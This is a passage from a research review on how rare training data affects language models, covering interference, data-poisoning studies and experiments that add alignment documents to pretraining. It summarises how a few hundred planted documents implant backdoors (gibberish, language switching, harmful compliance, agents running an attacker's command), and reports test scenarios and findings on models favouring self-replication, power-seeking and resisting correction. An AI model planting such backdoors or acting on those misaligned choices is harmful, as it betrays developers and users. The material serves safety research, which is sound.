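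To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues gave models 100 comparison examples in every hundredth batch and recorded the gradients. They focused on neurons in the first layer, where the task had the strongest effect on predictions. They used all 10,000 pairs to calculate the direction in which those neurons should move to improve at the task. They then compared this direction with each batch's gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

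When a batch contained the task, the similarity averaged 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch, even when the task was present.

The clearest difference was in the gradient from ordinary text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its similarity to the task direction averaged less than 0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so ordinary text had almost no consistent effect on what the model had learned about the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The proposed explanation is random collisions between the two directions.

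These figures support part of the theory by showing that, in the small model, ordinary text disturbs the parameters the task needs. But the average of 0.10 is positive, so ordinary text moved the neurons towards the task solution slightly more often than away from it. The measurement shows noise rather than a steady push in the wrong direction. Some of the difference between the models also follows from geometry, since random directions are more likely to be nearly at right angles in a wider model.

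### The same examples, further apart

A stronger test of interference keeps the number of rare examples fixed and changes only how far apart they are. The utility rule depends on overall frequency, so it predicts no difference.

In the simple 32-task model, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. The task made up about 0.06 per cent of all examples regardless of the gap. With the longest gap, 1,279 batches without the rare task were followed by one in which it made up nearly 400 of the 512 examples. Models of every width retained less of the task at the end of training when the gaps were longer, and the decline was much steeper in narrow models. Narrow models learned some of the task from each batch that contained it but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide models kept enough to build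 on.

The team repeated the test with OLMo models. They trained some on one comparison example in every batch, and others on 10 examples every 10 batches, 20 every 20, 50 every 50 or 100 every 100. The shorter gaps made almost no difference, but the longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task.

Supplying examples in bunches changes the number of updates as well as the gap. A model that sees 100 examples at once gets one update from them instead of 100, and in the 32-task simulations the team also capped the size of the gradient at each step. Some of the damage may therefore come from having fewer useful updates. The decay recorded between batches shows that forgetting also played a part, at least in the simple model.

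### Common and uncommon text in practice

Invented tasks give researchers exact control over frequency, but the theory should also help explain how models handle ordinary text. If larger models are better at learning uncommon material, the gap between common and uncommon subjects might narrow as models grow.

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured gaps in error between kinds of text in 255 models, 85 trained on each of three large text collections. They divided the error on one kind of text by the error on a reference kind and tracked how this ratio changed as training computation increased a hundredfold, with model size and data growing together.

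Gaps between academic subjects narrowed in larger runs. The researchers used questions from MMLU, a test covering dozens of subjects, and compared other subjects with science and mathematics. In the smallest runs on a collection of openly licensed text, the humanities were 29 per cent behind, the social sciences 16 per cent and the remaining subjects 19 per cent. In the largest runs, all three were within 5 per cent. On one collection of filtered web pages, the humanities gap narrowed only from 21 to 12 per cent.

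Models improved on every regional variety of written English as they grew, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Across ten varieties, those with more English speakers online gained more from scale, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84.

When Held and colleagues increased only the size of the model, the gaps changed much as before. When they kept the model at 40 million parameters and increased only the training data, every variety improved together and the gaps barely changed. This agrees with the finding that training a small model for longer doesn't give it what a larger model gains from its size.

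The widening gaps are harder to interpret. A larger model might use its extra capacity for moderately common material first, so the rarest varieties would fall further behind until the model was large enough to learn them. The study can't confirm this inference because the researchers used the number of people online as a stand-in for how much of each variety the training data contained. They didn't measure frequency for academic subjects either. The openly licensed collection contains many public legal documents, yet the humanities, which include law, started furthest behind on it.

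Comparing loss on individual words gives the theory somewhat more support. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared three Pythia models trained on the same data. The 2,500 most common words accounted for about 48 per cent of the 160-million-parameter model's loss and almost 70 per cent of the 1-billion-parameter model's loss. Total loss fell from 4.32 to 2.51 nats between these two models. By these figures, the contribution of common words fell by about 15 per cent and that of all other words by about two thirds. From 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, both contributions fell by about a tenth.

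Held and colleagues also measured how much probability the models, which had no post-training, gave to answers that endorse risky AI behaviour. With more computation, the models gave more probability to answers that favour self-improvement, influence and self-replication. Support for scheming and for resisting correction stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. The study doesn't establish whether these differences came from how often each attitude appeared in the training text.

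### How far the explanation extends

Huang and colleagues present interference as only part of the reason larger models learn more. Larger models can also represent more complicated functions and may need fewer examples to learn the same thing. The researchers did not test the largest language models. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, so extremely rare tasks may behave differently. In the language model experiments, they varied only task frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

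They also left out models trained far beyond the usual amount for their size, as many small commercial models are. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on such models. The researchers trained models on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalizing any change in what the models had learned before. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish with little loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but mixing samples of the earlier data into the new training reduced forgetting far more than size did.

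Large models forget less, perhaps partly because they train on less new text per parameter. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia models that continued training on Korean text. It was 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million parameters and about 0.1 in one with 12 billion. But all the models had the same training budget, so the largest trained on much less new text for its size. When the researchers extended the training, they found that forgetting in large models was "deferred rather than absent".

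The same problem affects the OLMo comparison. In a full run, the 20-million-parameter model trained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter and the 1-billion-parameter model on about 160. If the larger model had trained on as many tokens per parameter as the smaller one, it might have retained rare lessons less well.

### What spacing could mean for alignment data

None of these experiments used alignment data, so applying their results to it is an inference. If the results carry over, retention depends on the gap between documents that teach the same lesson, rather than between alignment documents in general. Suppose that alignment data makes up one per cent of the text, that each document is 1,000 tokens long and that the documents are spread evenly. Every million tokens then contains ten alignment documents. If they teach 100 principles equally often, each principle comes up about once every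 10 million tokens. With 10,000 unrelated lessons, each comes up only once every billion tokens, the gap at which the 100-million-parameter model in Zuo and colleagues' experiment began to forget individual passages.

A developer training a small model would therefore do better to spread each lesson through the data than to deliver it in widely separated bursts. But closer spacing can make a model overfit after fewer repetitions, particularly when documents repeat word for word. An overfitted model has learned its examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 800 million tokens of mathematics, repeated many times and mixed with web text. Test performance peaked after about 30 repetitions when each cycle included 50 million tokens of web text, and after about 175 when it included 800 million, which put more time between repetitions. Writing several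 documents about each principle might avoid this problem, because the lesson could recur often in different wording.

The best gap between reviews may also change during training. In *FOREVER* (2026), models learning new material forgot less of the old material when reviews started close together and grew further apart than when the same number of reviews were evenly spaced. *When to Review* (2026) proposes scheduling reviews separately for each example, since some are harder to retain. Both studies concern models that have already finished pretraining, so they don't test when to introduce safety material during pretraining.

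The largest uncertainty is how alignment data interacts with the text around it. Huang and colleagues' theory, like Gu and colleagues', assumes that the rare material has nothing in common with the rest of the training data. If web text also teaches honesty, training on it could reinforce the lesson between alignment documents. Stories about AI systems that deceive their makers could weaken that lesson, and would do so more directly than the random collisions in the OLMo experiment.

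## The case that a fixed number of examples is enough

Studies of data poisoning mostly find that a fixed set of examples still affects a model when more ordinary text is added to the training data. This is evidence against the idea that models ignore material below a threshold share. Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data to teach a model an unwanted behaviour, often a backdoor, which is a response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers used to describe these attacks by the share of the data an attacker controls, for example 0.1 per cent. Attacks on large models therefore looked impractical, because even a small share of a huge dataset is a large number of documents.

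### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of documents matters instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

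The documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was a much smaller share of the data for the larger models:

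| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Average gap between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

Models of different sizes also picked up the response after a similar number of planted documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

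In a second experiment, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Planted examples made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. But the model needed more examples in total when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that learning the response takes a certain number of successive updates, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that models learn less from examples that are bunched together.

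Further training on clean text weakened the effect. When the Pythia models trained for at least 1,700 more steps without planted examples, they gradually responded in German less often. In a fine-tuning experiment where all the planted examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward removed the effect almost completely. In the main experiment, the 250 documents were spread throughout training, so the models were still training on new ones near the end.

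### How the number varies with the behaviour

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed. A dataset 100 times larger needs only about three more planted examples, according to the formula the team fitted to these runs.

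The number of examples needed does depend on how the model is trained. When the researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number required for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16.

The number of examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to take a hidden action while working as an agent with software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The success rate showed no steady trend with the planted examples' share of the data.

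A harder behaviour needed far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in pretraining data to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. After ordinary post-training, they gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt. In a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish, produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. About 500,000 documents, or 0.1 per cent of the text, raised this to 20 per cent. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single run, and post-training may have removed some of what the model had learned.

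*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a counterexample, a fine-tuning attack whose success depended on the share of planted examples rather than their number.

Earlier, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the fine-tuning data, made Llama models substantially safer. The result fits both the view that a fixed number of examples is enough and the view that a fixed share of the data is needed, because both figures describe the same dataset.

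### Whether larger models learn from fewer examples

In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, model size and the amount of training text grew together. The number of examples needed could therefore have stayed constant because two effects offset each other, with larger models learning from fewer examples while the extra text diluted those examples.

Some evidence suggests that larger models learn from fewer examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models were significantly more susceptible to poisoning and learned harmful behaviour more quickly from very little harmful data.

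Hu and colleagues separated the two effects by training models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same 0.1 per cent share of planted documents. With a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, the attack worked on 13 per cent of prompts at 600 million parameters, 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion. The success rate at 1.7 billion varied from 24 to 84 per cent across repeated runs, but the average rose with model size for both kinds of trigger the team tried.

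Larger models may not have an advantage in learning every kind of lesson. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much planted text shifted a model's preference between two named things. Before fine-tuning, the shift was about the same at every size tested. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

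### When ordinary data strengthens the lesson

Adding clean data can even make a fixed set of examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an American bird name that has fallen out of use since 1838. Earlier work had found that such names can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona. With these 600 examples alone, the persona appeared in at most 10 per cent of replies to Michael. They then added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use. This reduced the old names to about 3 per cent of the data, but the persona appeared in 72 per cent of one model's replies to Michael and 77 per cent of the other's. It remained rare in replies to other users.

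The explanation they propose is contrast. When every example contains both a bird question and the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them calls for old-fashioned language. Training tends to credit the bird question, which makes up most of the prompt, so the persona doesn't carry over to other conversations with Michael. The clean examples show that bird questions alone don't call for it, which leaves the name. A simple regression model expresses this as

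strength of the response to the trigger = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *m*)).

Here *n* is the number of examples with the trait, and *m* is the number of clean examples. *q* is the similarity between the two kinds of example, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

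With the illustrative constants *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 examples alone give a strength of 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76 per cent. As the clean data grows without limit, the strength approaches 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*), which depends only on the number of examples, *n*, and not on their share of the data.

The experiments also showed that a minimum number of examples was needed. When the hidden trait was answering in German, one model needed about 500, however much clean data surrounded them. Adding clean data weakened the effect again once batches averaged fewer than one example each. Unrelated clean data usually didn't strengthen the lesson. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, where most text has little in common with any particular lesson, so the effect may be much weaker there.

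### Fitting a fixed count to the threshold law

A constant number of examples can be compatible with the threshold law from the biography experiments. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, model size and training text both grow about 22-fold, so the share of the text made up by 250 documents falls about 22-fold. The threshold falls faster over the same range, 35-fold by the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured or 52-fold by the one they predicted. If 250 documents are above the threshold for the smallest model, they should be further above it for the largest. This is an inference, since neither team made the comparison.

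The planted documents probably appeared well above the frequency needed for learning at every model size. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each one appeared about once every 100 million tokens. If the measured law extends to larger models, a 600-million-parameter model should be able to learn something that appears once every 1.3 billion tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter model something that appears once every 44 billion. The planted documents appeared more than 25 times as often as that in both cases.

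If so, something other than a frequency threshold explains why 100 documents failed. The runs with half and double the usual text also suggest this. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents in 6 billion tokens failed even though they made up a larger share of the text (0.0028 per cent) than the 250 documents in 24 billion tokens that worked (0.0018 per cent).

The simplest reading is that a model needs enough examples to learn a lesson, and they must appear often enough for it to retain the lesson. The models trained on 100 planted documents had too few examples. At low mixing ratios, Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography many times, but too infrequently.

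On this reading, the two views conflict most for small models trained on very large amounts of text. If the text grows but the model doesn't, the threshold stays the same while the frequency of a fixed set of documents falls. By the extrapolated law, 250 documents would drop below the threshold of a 600-million-parameter model after about 320 billion tokens, or about 530 tokens per parameter. The finding by Souly and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that a fixed count would be enough for a small commercial model. They trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 840.

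The calculation has two weak points. First, the law assumes a fully trained model, and most of the evidence for it comes from small models. Gu and colleagues trained their 70-million-parameter model on at least 450 tokens per parameter in the main runs, compared with about 20 for most of the poisoned models. The law may not hold for large models trained on so few tokens per parameter.

The second is that a single trigger takes up far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies. Learning one person's employer lowers a model's loss by a few bits each time that person comes up. Learning to switch to German after a trigger improves the model's predictions for the German text that follows, so each bit of capacity may lower loss by more. The threshold for a trigger could then be much lower than for a biography, and 250 documents could remain enough for much longer than the calculation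 suggests.

### Why a value is harder to teach than a trigger

A backdoor is close to the easiest thing a model could learn from rare data. The trigger phrase is distinctive and almost never appears in other text, so ordinary documents seldom train the model to respond to it differently. All 250 documents also teach the same kind of response. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple backdoors and left open whether more complex behaviour requires more data.

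A value such as honesty has no single cue. A model has to apply it when a customer asks about a faulty product, when a test it was told to pass turns out to be impossible, and when nobody is likely to check its work. Unlike a trigger phrase, these situations also appear in ordinary web text, from which the model may learn to be dishonest.

Preferences are somewhat closer to values than triggers are, and they seem to respond to rare data more gradually. In the propaganda experiment, the 65-million-parameter model favoured the promoted option 55 per cent of the time without planted text. That share rose to 58 per cent when planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, 65 per cent at 0.01 per cent and 74 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Even the smallest amount had some effect on this very small model.

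The contrast that helps a model learn a backdoor could also limit what it learns from alignment data. Clarke and colleagues' models learned from clean examples to use the old-fashioned persona only with Michael. If alignment documents have a recognisable style, a model might likewise learn from the surrounding web text that AI systems behave well only in documents of that style. This is an inference from fine-tuning experiments, but it suggests that developers should vary the format and setting of alignment documents as well as increase their number.

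The number of documents needed to teach a value depends on how many separate lessons the value contains. Tice and colleagues used 5 billion tokens of alignment data, which would be 5 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. That is enough for 20,000 lessons if each takes 250 documents, but only ten if each takes the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used to teach a single agent behaviour.

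## The case that one per cent of alignment documents changes behaviour

Few researchers have tested alignment data directly, because every comparison means pretraining another model. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) describes an early experiment that used very small models, with about 124 million parameters, to limit the computation needed. An automatic scorer, used in place of human judges, marked each piece of the training text as good or bad. When later prompted with the "good" mark, the models produced unwanted content, such as insults and private details, up to ten times less often than ordinary models did. Marking the text from the start also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on similar feedback.

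Those marks covered all of the training text, whereas alignment documents make up only a small part of it.

### One model with four kinds of training text

Tice and colleagues compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, to familiarise the models with the test format.

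The first version used ordinary text. For the second, the team removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, along with documents that paired a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, which the team replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The other two versions kept the ordinary text and added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about one per cent of the total. The AI systems in those documents behave badly in one version and well in the other.

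The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

The team generated documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, which were based on essays, blog posts and podcasts. Each of these scenarios had, on average, about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents. The team held back the other 1,503 scenarios, which were based on a textbook, and generated no documents for them. Small models often favour whichever answer comes first, so the team asked every question in eight formats, half of them with the answers reversed, and averaged the results.

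Before post-training, the models had these misalignment rates:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| AI-related text removed, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and doing both was only slightly better than adding the documents alone. Misaligned documents had a small effect on the matching scenarios and none on the held-out ones. The improvement on the held-out scenarios shows that the model had not just memorised an answer to each question, although the textbook covers many of the same risks as the essays and blog posts.

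Random guessing would give a misalignment rate of 50 per cent. The ordinary model's rate was 45 per cent, which may reflect the lack of a clear expectation about how an AI behaves more than a tendency to behave badly. This is an inference, but if it is right, the aligned documents mainly gave the model an expectation it had largely lacked, which may be easier than overturning a strong one.

The documents were also less rare than a share of one per cent might suggest. There were about 2,800 aligned documents per scenario in roughly 555 billion tokens, or about one every 200 million tokens. By the threshold law from the biography experiments, a model of this size should be able to learn something that appears once every 20 billion tokens. Documents about each scenario appeared about 100 times as often as that, so the result doesn't conflict with the capacity view.

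If models learned each scenario separately, the same law would put each one below the threshold in models with fewer than about 120 million parameters. But the scenarios have a lot in common, so a much smaller model might still learn what they share.

### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of which concerned safety, and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The team tested them with several system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before a conversation. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the misalignment rate was 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text, 28 per cent for the filtered model and 9 per cent for the model trained with aligned documents. Without a system prompt, the rate was 35 per cent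 for the ordinary model and 13 per cent for the model trained with aligned documents.

Without a system prompt, the aligned model got slightly worse in post-training, going from 9 to 13 per cent. Tice and colleagues think the safety conversations were a poor match for the test. Those conversations deal mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic content, while the test scenarios concern deception and power-seeking. The 25-point advantage therefore shows that alignment documents add something to post-training aimed at other problems, but the gap might be smaller if a developer also aimed post-training at deception and power-seeking.

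Two other open models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, had misalignment rates of 8 and 13 per cent with the same system prompt and none of these documents. Both had much more training than the models in the experiment, which scored about as well as the older Llama 2 on standard tests. The documents brought a lightly trained model to a rate that more thoroughly trained models reach without them. The experiment does not show whether the documents would also improve those stronger models.

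After post-training with the same prompt, the model trained on misaligned documents had a surprisingly low rate of 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to find and correct in post-training. Timing seems to matter, because when the misaligned documents came only near the end of training, the rate after post-training was 42 or 43 per cent, higher than the ordinary model's.

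### Adding the documents early or late

Repeating pretraining for every change to the alignment data would be very expensive, so Tice and colleagues tested whether the documents could be added later in training. One model received half a billion tokens of aligned documents during midtraining only. Another received the same documents in an extra stage after midtraining, mixed with half a billion tokens of earlier midtraining data. The table gives misalignment rates on the scenarios with matching documents.

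| Timing of the aligned documents | Tokens of documents | Share of text at that stage | Before post-training | After post-training, no prompt | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | about 1% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | about 1% | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra final stage only | 0.5 billion | 50% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

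Using alignment documents only in the final stage worked nearly as well as using them throughout the run, with less than a tenth as many documents. They made up less than 0.1 per cent of everything the model had trained on, but half of the text in the final stage. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would learn from a 0.1 per cent share spread evenly through training, and the team didn't test half a billion tokens spread that way.

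Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect the later they came. This fits the interference view, because less ordinary text followed to overwrite them. After post-training the order changed, and the model that had seen the documents only in midtraining did worst of the three. It had seen as many documents as the model with the extra stage, but at a much lower concentration and with more ordinary text afterwards. Either difference could explain the gap.

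Some of the documents may have been unnecessary. The team tested its models at intervals during midtraining, and the misalignment rate usually approached its final level early. That fits the view that a fixed number of examples is enough, although a falling learning rate could also make the later documents less effective.

The content of the documents mattered as well as their share. In a separate comparison using only filtered text, the researchers replaced the scenario-based documents with fiction that made up one or two per cent of midtraining. One set, of 881 million tokens, retold classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a friendly AI companion. The other, of 346 million tokens, contained stories about a virtuous character with a specially invented name. Both sets did much worse than the scenario-based documents. Many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and these stories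 mostly lacked the high-stakes situations in the test, so one per cent of the training text can contain very different amounts of relevant material.

### What the model lost

The aligned documents were added to the ordinary text without replacing any of it. Any loss of ability must therefore come from competition inside the model, side effects of the added text, or chance.

Averaged over seven standard tests, the model trained on ordinary text scored 49 per cent after post-training. The model with aligned documents throughout scored 45, and the two models that got them late scored 47. The losses were uneven:

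| Test | Ordinary text | Documents throughout | Midtraining only | Extra final stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |

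If alignment documents took up room a model would otherwise use for rare knowledge, its scores on obscure facts would likely fall. Those scores barely changed, but at 11 per cent they had little room to fall. The other losses don't form a clear pattern. When the researchers added the same documents to filtered text, the model's scores in common sense and school science held steady, but its arithmetic score fell to 24 per cent. Adding misaligned documents to ordinary text lowered the common-sense score by 12 points, about as much as adding aligned ones did.

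Tice and colleagues offer two explanations. The creators of the web text had tuned it to produce high scores on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower those scores. The added documents also changed the order in which the models saw the rest of the data. The researchers did only one training run for each mixture, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the documents competed for capacity.

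### Reflections added to ordinary documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller share of tokens spread over many more documents. They started from the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker in pretraining, and that post-training selects a mixture of them to serve as the assistant. They aimed to put the desired speaker into the text from the start.

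The team wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. Another language model then read the beginnings of selected web documents and used the constitution to write a short first-person comment, or reflection, on each. The team inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a special token that marked the change of speaker. About 10 per cent of documents received a reflection. A classifier had rated half of these documents, measured in tokens, as harmful, and the rest were a random sample of harmless ones. Because the reflections averaged only 53 tokens, they made up about 0.55 per cent of the training text.

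The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. They then post-trained the models, including those trained without reflections, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the same values and cited the same constitution.

In one test, the models had to choose from four reasonable-sounding actions the one that fits the constitution. Another, based on an existing set of dilemmas, measured how often they chose a risky action. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The table compares models that saw reflections throughout pretraining with models that saw none.

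| Improvement from reflections | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers on the constitution | 11 points | 12 points |
| More correct answers on the hardest third of those questions | about 6 points | about 18 points |
| Fewer risky choices in the dilemmas | 2 points | 18 points |

Reflections made up about the same share of the text at both sizes, so the share alone can't explain why only the larger model gained much on the dilemmas. The smaller model may have lacked capacity, but the larger model also trained on five times as much text and about five times as many reflections, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A developer who had tried the method only on the smaller model would have concluded that it did almost nothing for the dilemmas.

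Timing mattered more here than in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Minder and colleagues trained another 3-billion-parameter model on the same reflections, but only in the last stage of pretraining. It resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers at least as well as the model that had seen reflections from the start. However, it scored only slightly better on the constitution than a model with no reflections, and no better in the dilemmas. There, it made risky choices about 19 points more often than the model with early reflections.

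The two results may differ because the teams taught and tested different things. In the earlier experiment, the late documents described an AI making choices very like those in the test. In the other, the reflections commented on web pages about all kinds of subjects, and the test dilemmas were unlike anything the team had targeted. A concentrated batch of documents late in training may be enough to teach choices like those the documents describe, but too little to change behaviour in unfamiliar dilemmas. This is an inference, because no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of data.

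The benefit also depended on post-training. Before it, early reflections had lowered the rate of risky choices by less than 3 points. The 18-point gap appeared only after the models trained on conversations that expressed the same values. When the team used the original answers from public datasets instead, the advantage in the dilemmas largely disappeared.

To check whether the values came from pretraining and not only from the conversations, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article, on average 21 per cent as often as after full post-training, while the model without reflections never cited it. After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, every model did worse on both tests, but the advantage of early reflections remained.

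The one exception was the dilemmas about whether an AI accepts correction from humans, where the model without reflections made the fewest risky choices. A model that has learned strong values may be less willing to let people change them. But the test had few dilemmas in some categories, and the researchers don't establish a cause.

The form of the material mattered, as it did in the comparison with fiction. In trials with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents left scores on the constitution close to those of ordinary pretraining. The team also noticed a small loss of general ability in the 3-billion-parameter models that received reflections late. The team suggests that these models may have used capacity on the new speaker that would otherwise have held facts, but says the loss could equally be due to chance.

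### One run, simple questions and close matches

Both experiments are small by commercial standards. Tice and colleagues used a single model size and trained each version once, at a cost of about $35,000. Their error bars show how much the answers changed with the wording of the questions, not how much the results would change if the model were trained again. Tice and colleagues cite other research in which repeated pretraining runs behaved very similarly. A fall from 45 to 9 per cent is also too large to be plausibly due to chance, but differences of a few points between their models deserve little weight.

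In a December 2025 draft, Tice and colleagues reported that after about 120 million tokens of harmless extra training on coding and multiple-choice questions, the models moved back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. But in a longer test with 728 million tokens, the rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them.

Minder and colleagues faced similar doubts about *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Readers of an early post, which covered only the smaller model, pointed out that the difference between early and late reflections was not statistically significant and that some of the tests were so easy that most models scored nearly perfectly. The researchers partly agreed and developed harder tests for the full paper. The paper's confidence intervals still cover only variation between test questions, not between training runs.

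The questions are simple, and a model that picks the honest action from a list of two might behave differently during a long task with tools and a goal. Tice and colleagues say their models were not capable enough for such tests. To check that the questions measure what they should, the researchers tested them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the answers are clear, but it also shows that a model can identify the aligned answer without being disposed to choose it. A low misalignment rate could therefore partly reflect a better ability to recognise what people expect from an AI. OpenAI later pointed out that the experiment also did not cover the reasoning training that leading models go through, or behaviour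 in realistic agent tasks.

A reader of the draft suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. The poor results from fiction support this suspicion, but the researchers replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how an AI should behave. Both explanations are possible, because the stories differed from the other documents in subject as well as in the density of such description. Telling the explanations apart would require equally dense documents about situations far from the test.

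The same reader doubted that the documents had to be included in pretraining. If a developer trained an ordinary model on them afterwards and then gave it the same post-training, the effect might last just as long. It would then come from the documents' content, whatever their position in training. The final-stage experiment in the finished paper supports this for the two-choice scenarios, where the late documents worked almost as well. The dilemmas in Minder and colleagues' experiment suggest that position does matter. The answer may depend on how far the model has to generalise beyond the examples.

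### No protection against narrow harmful training

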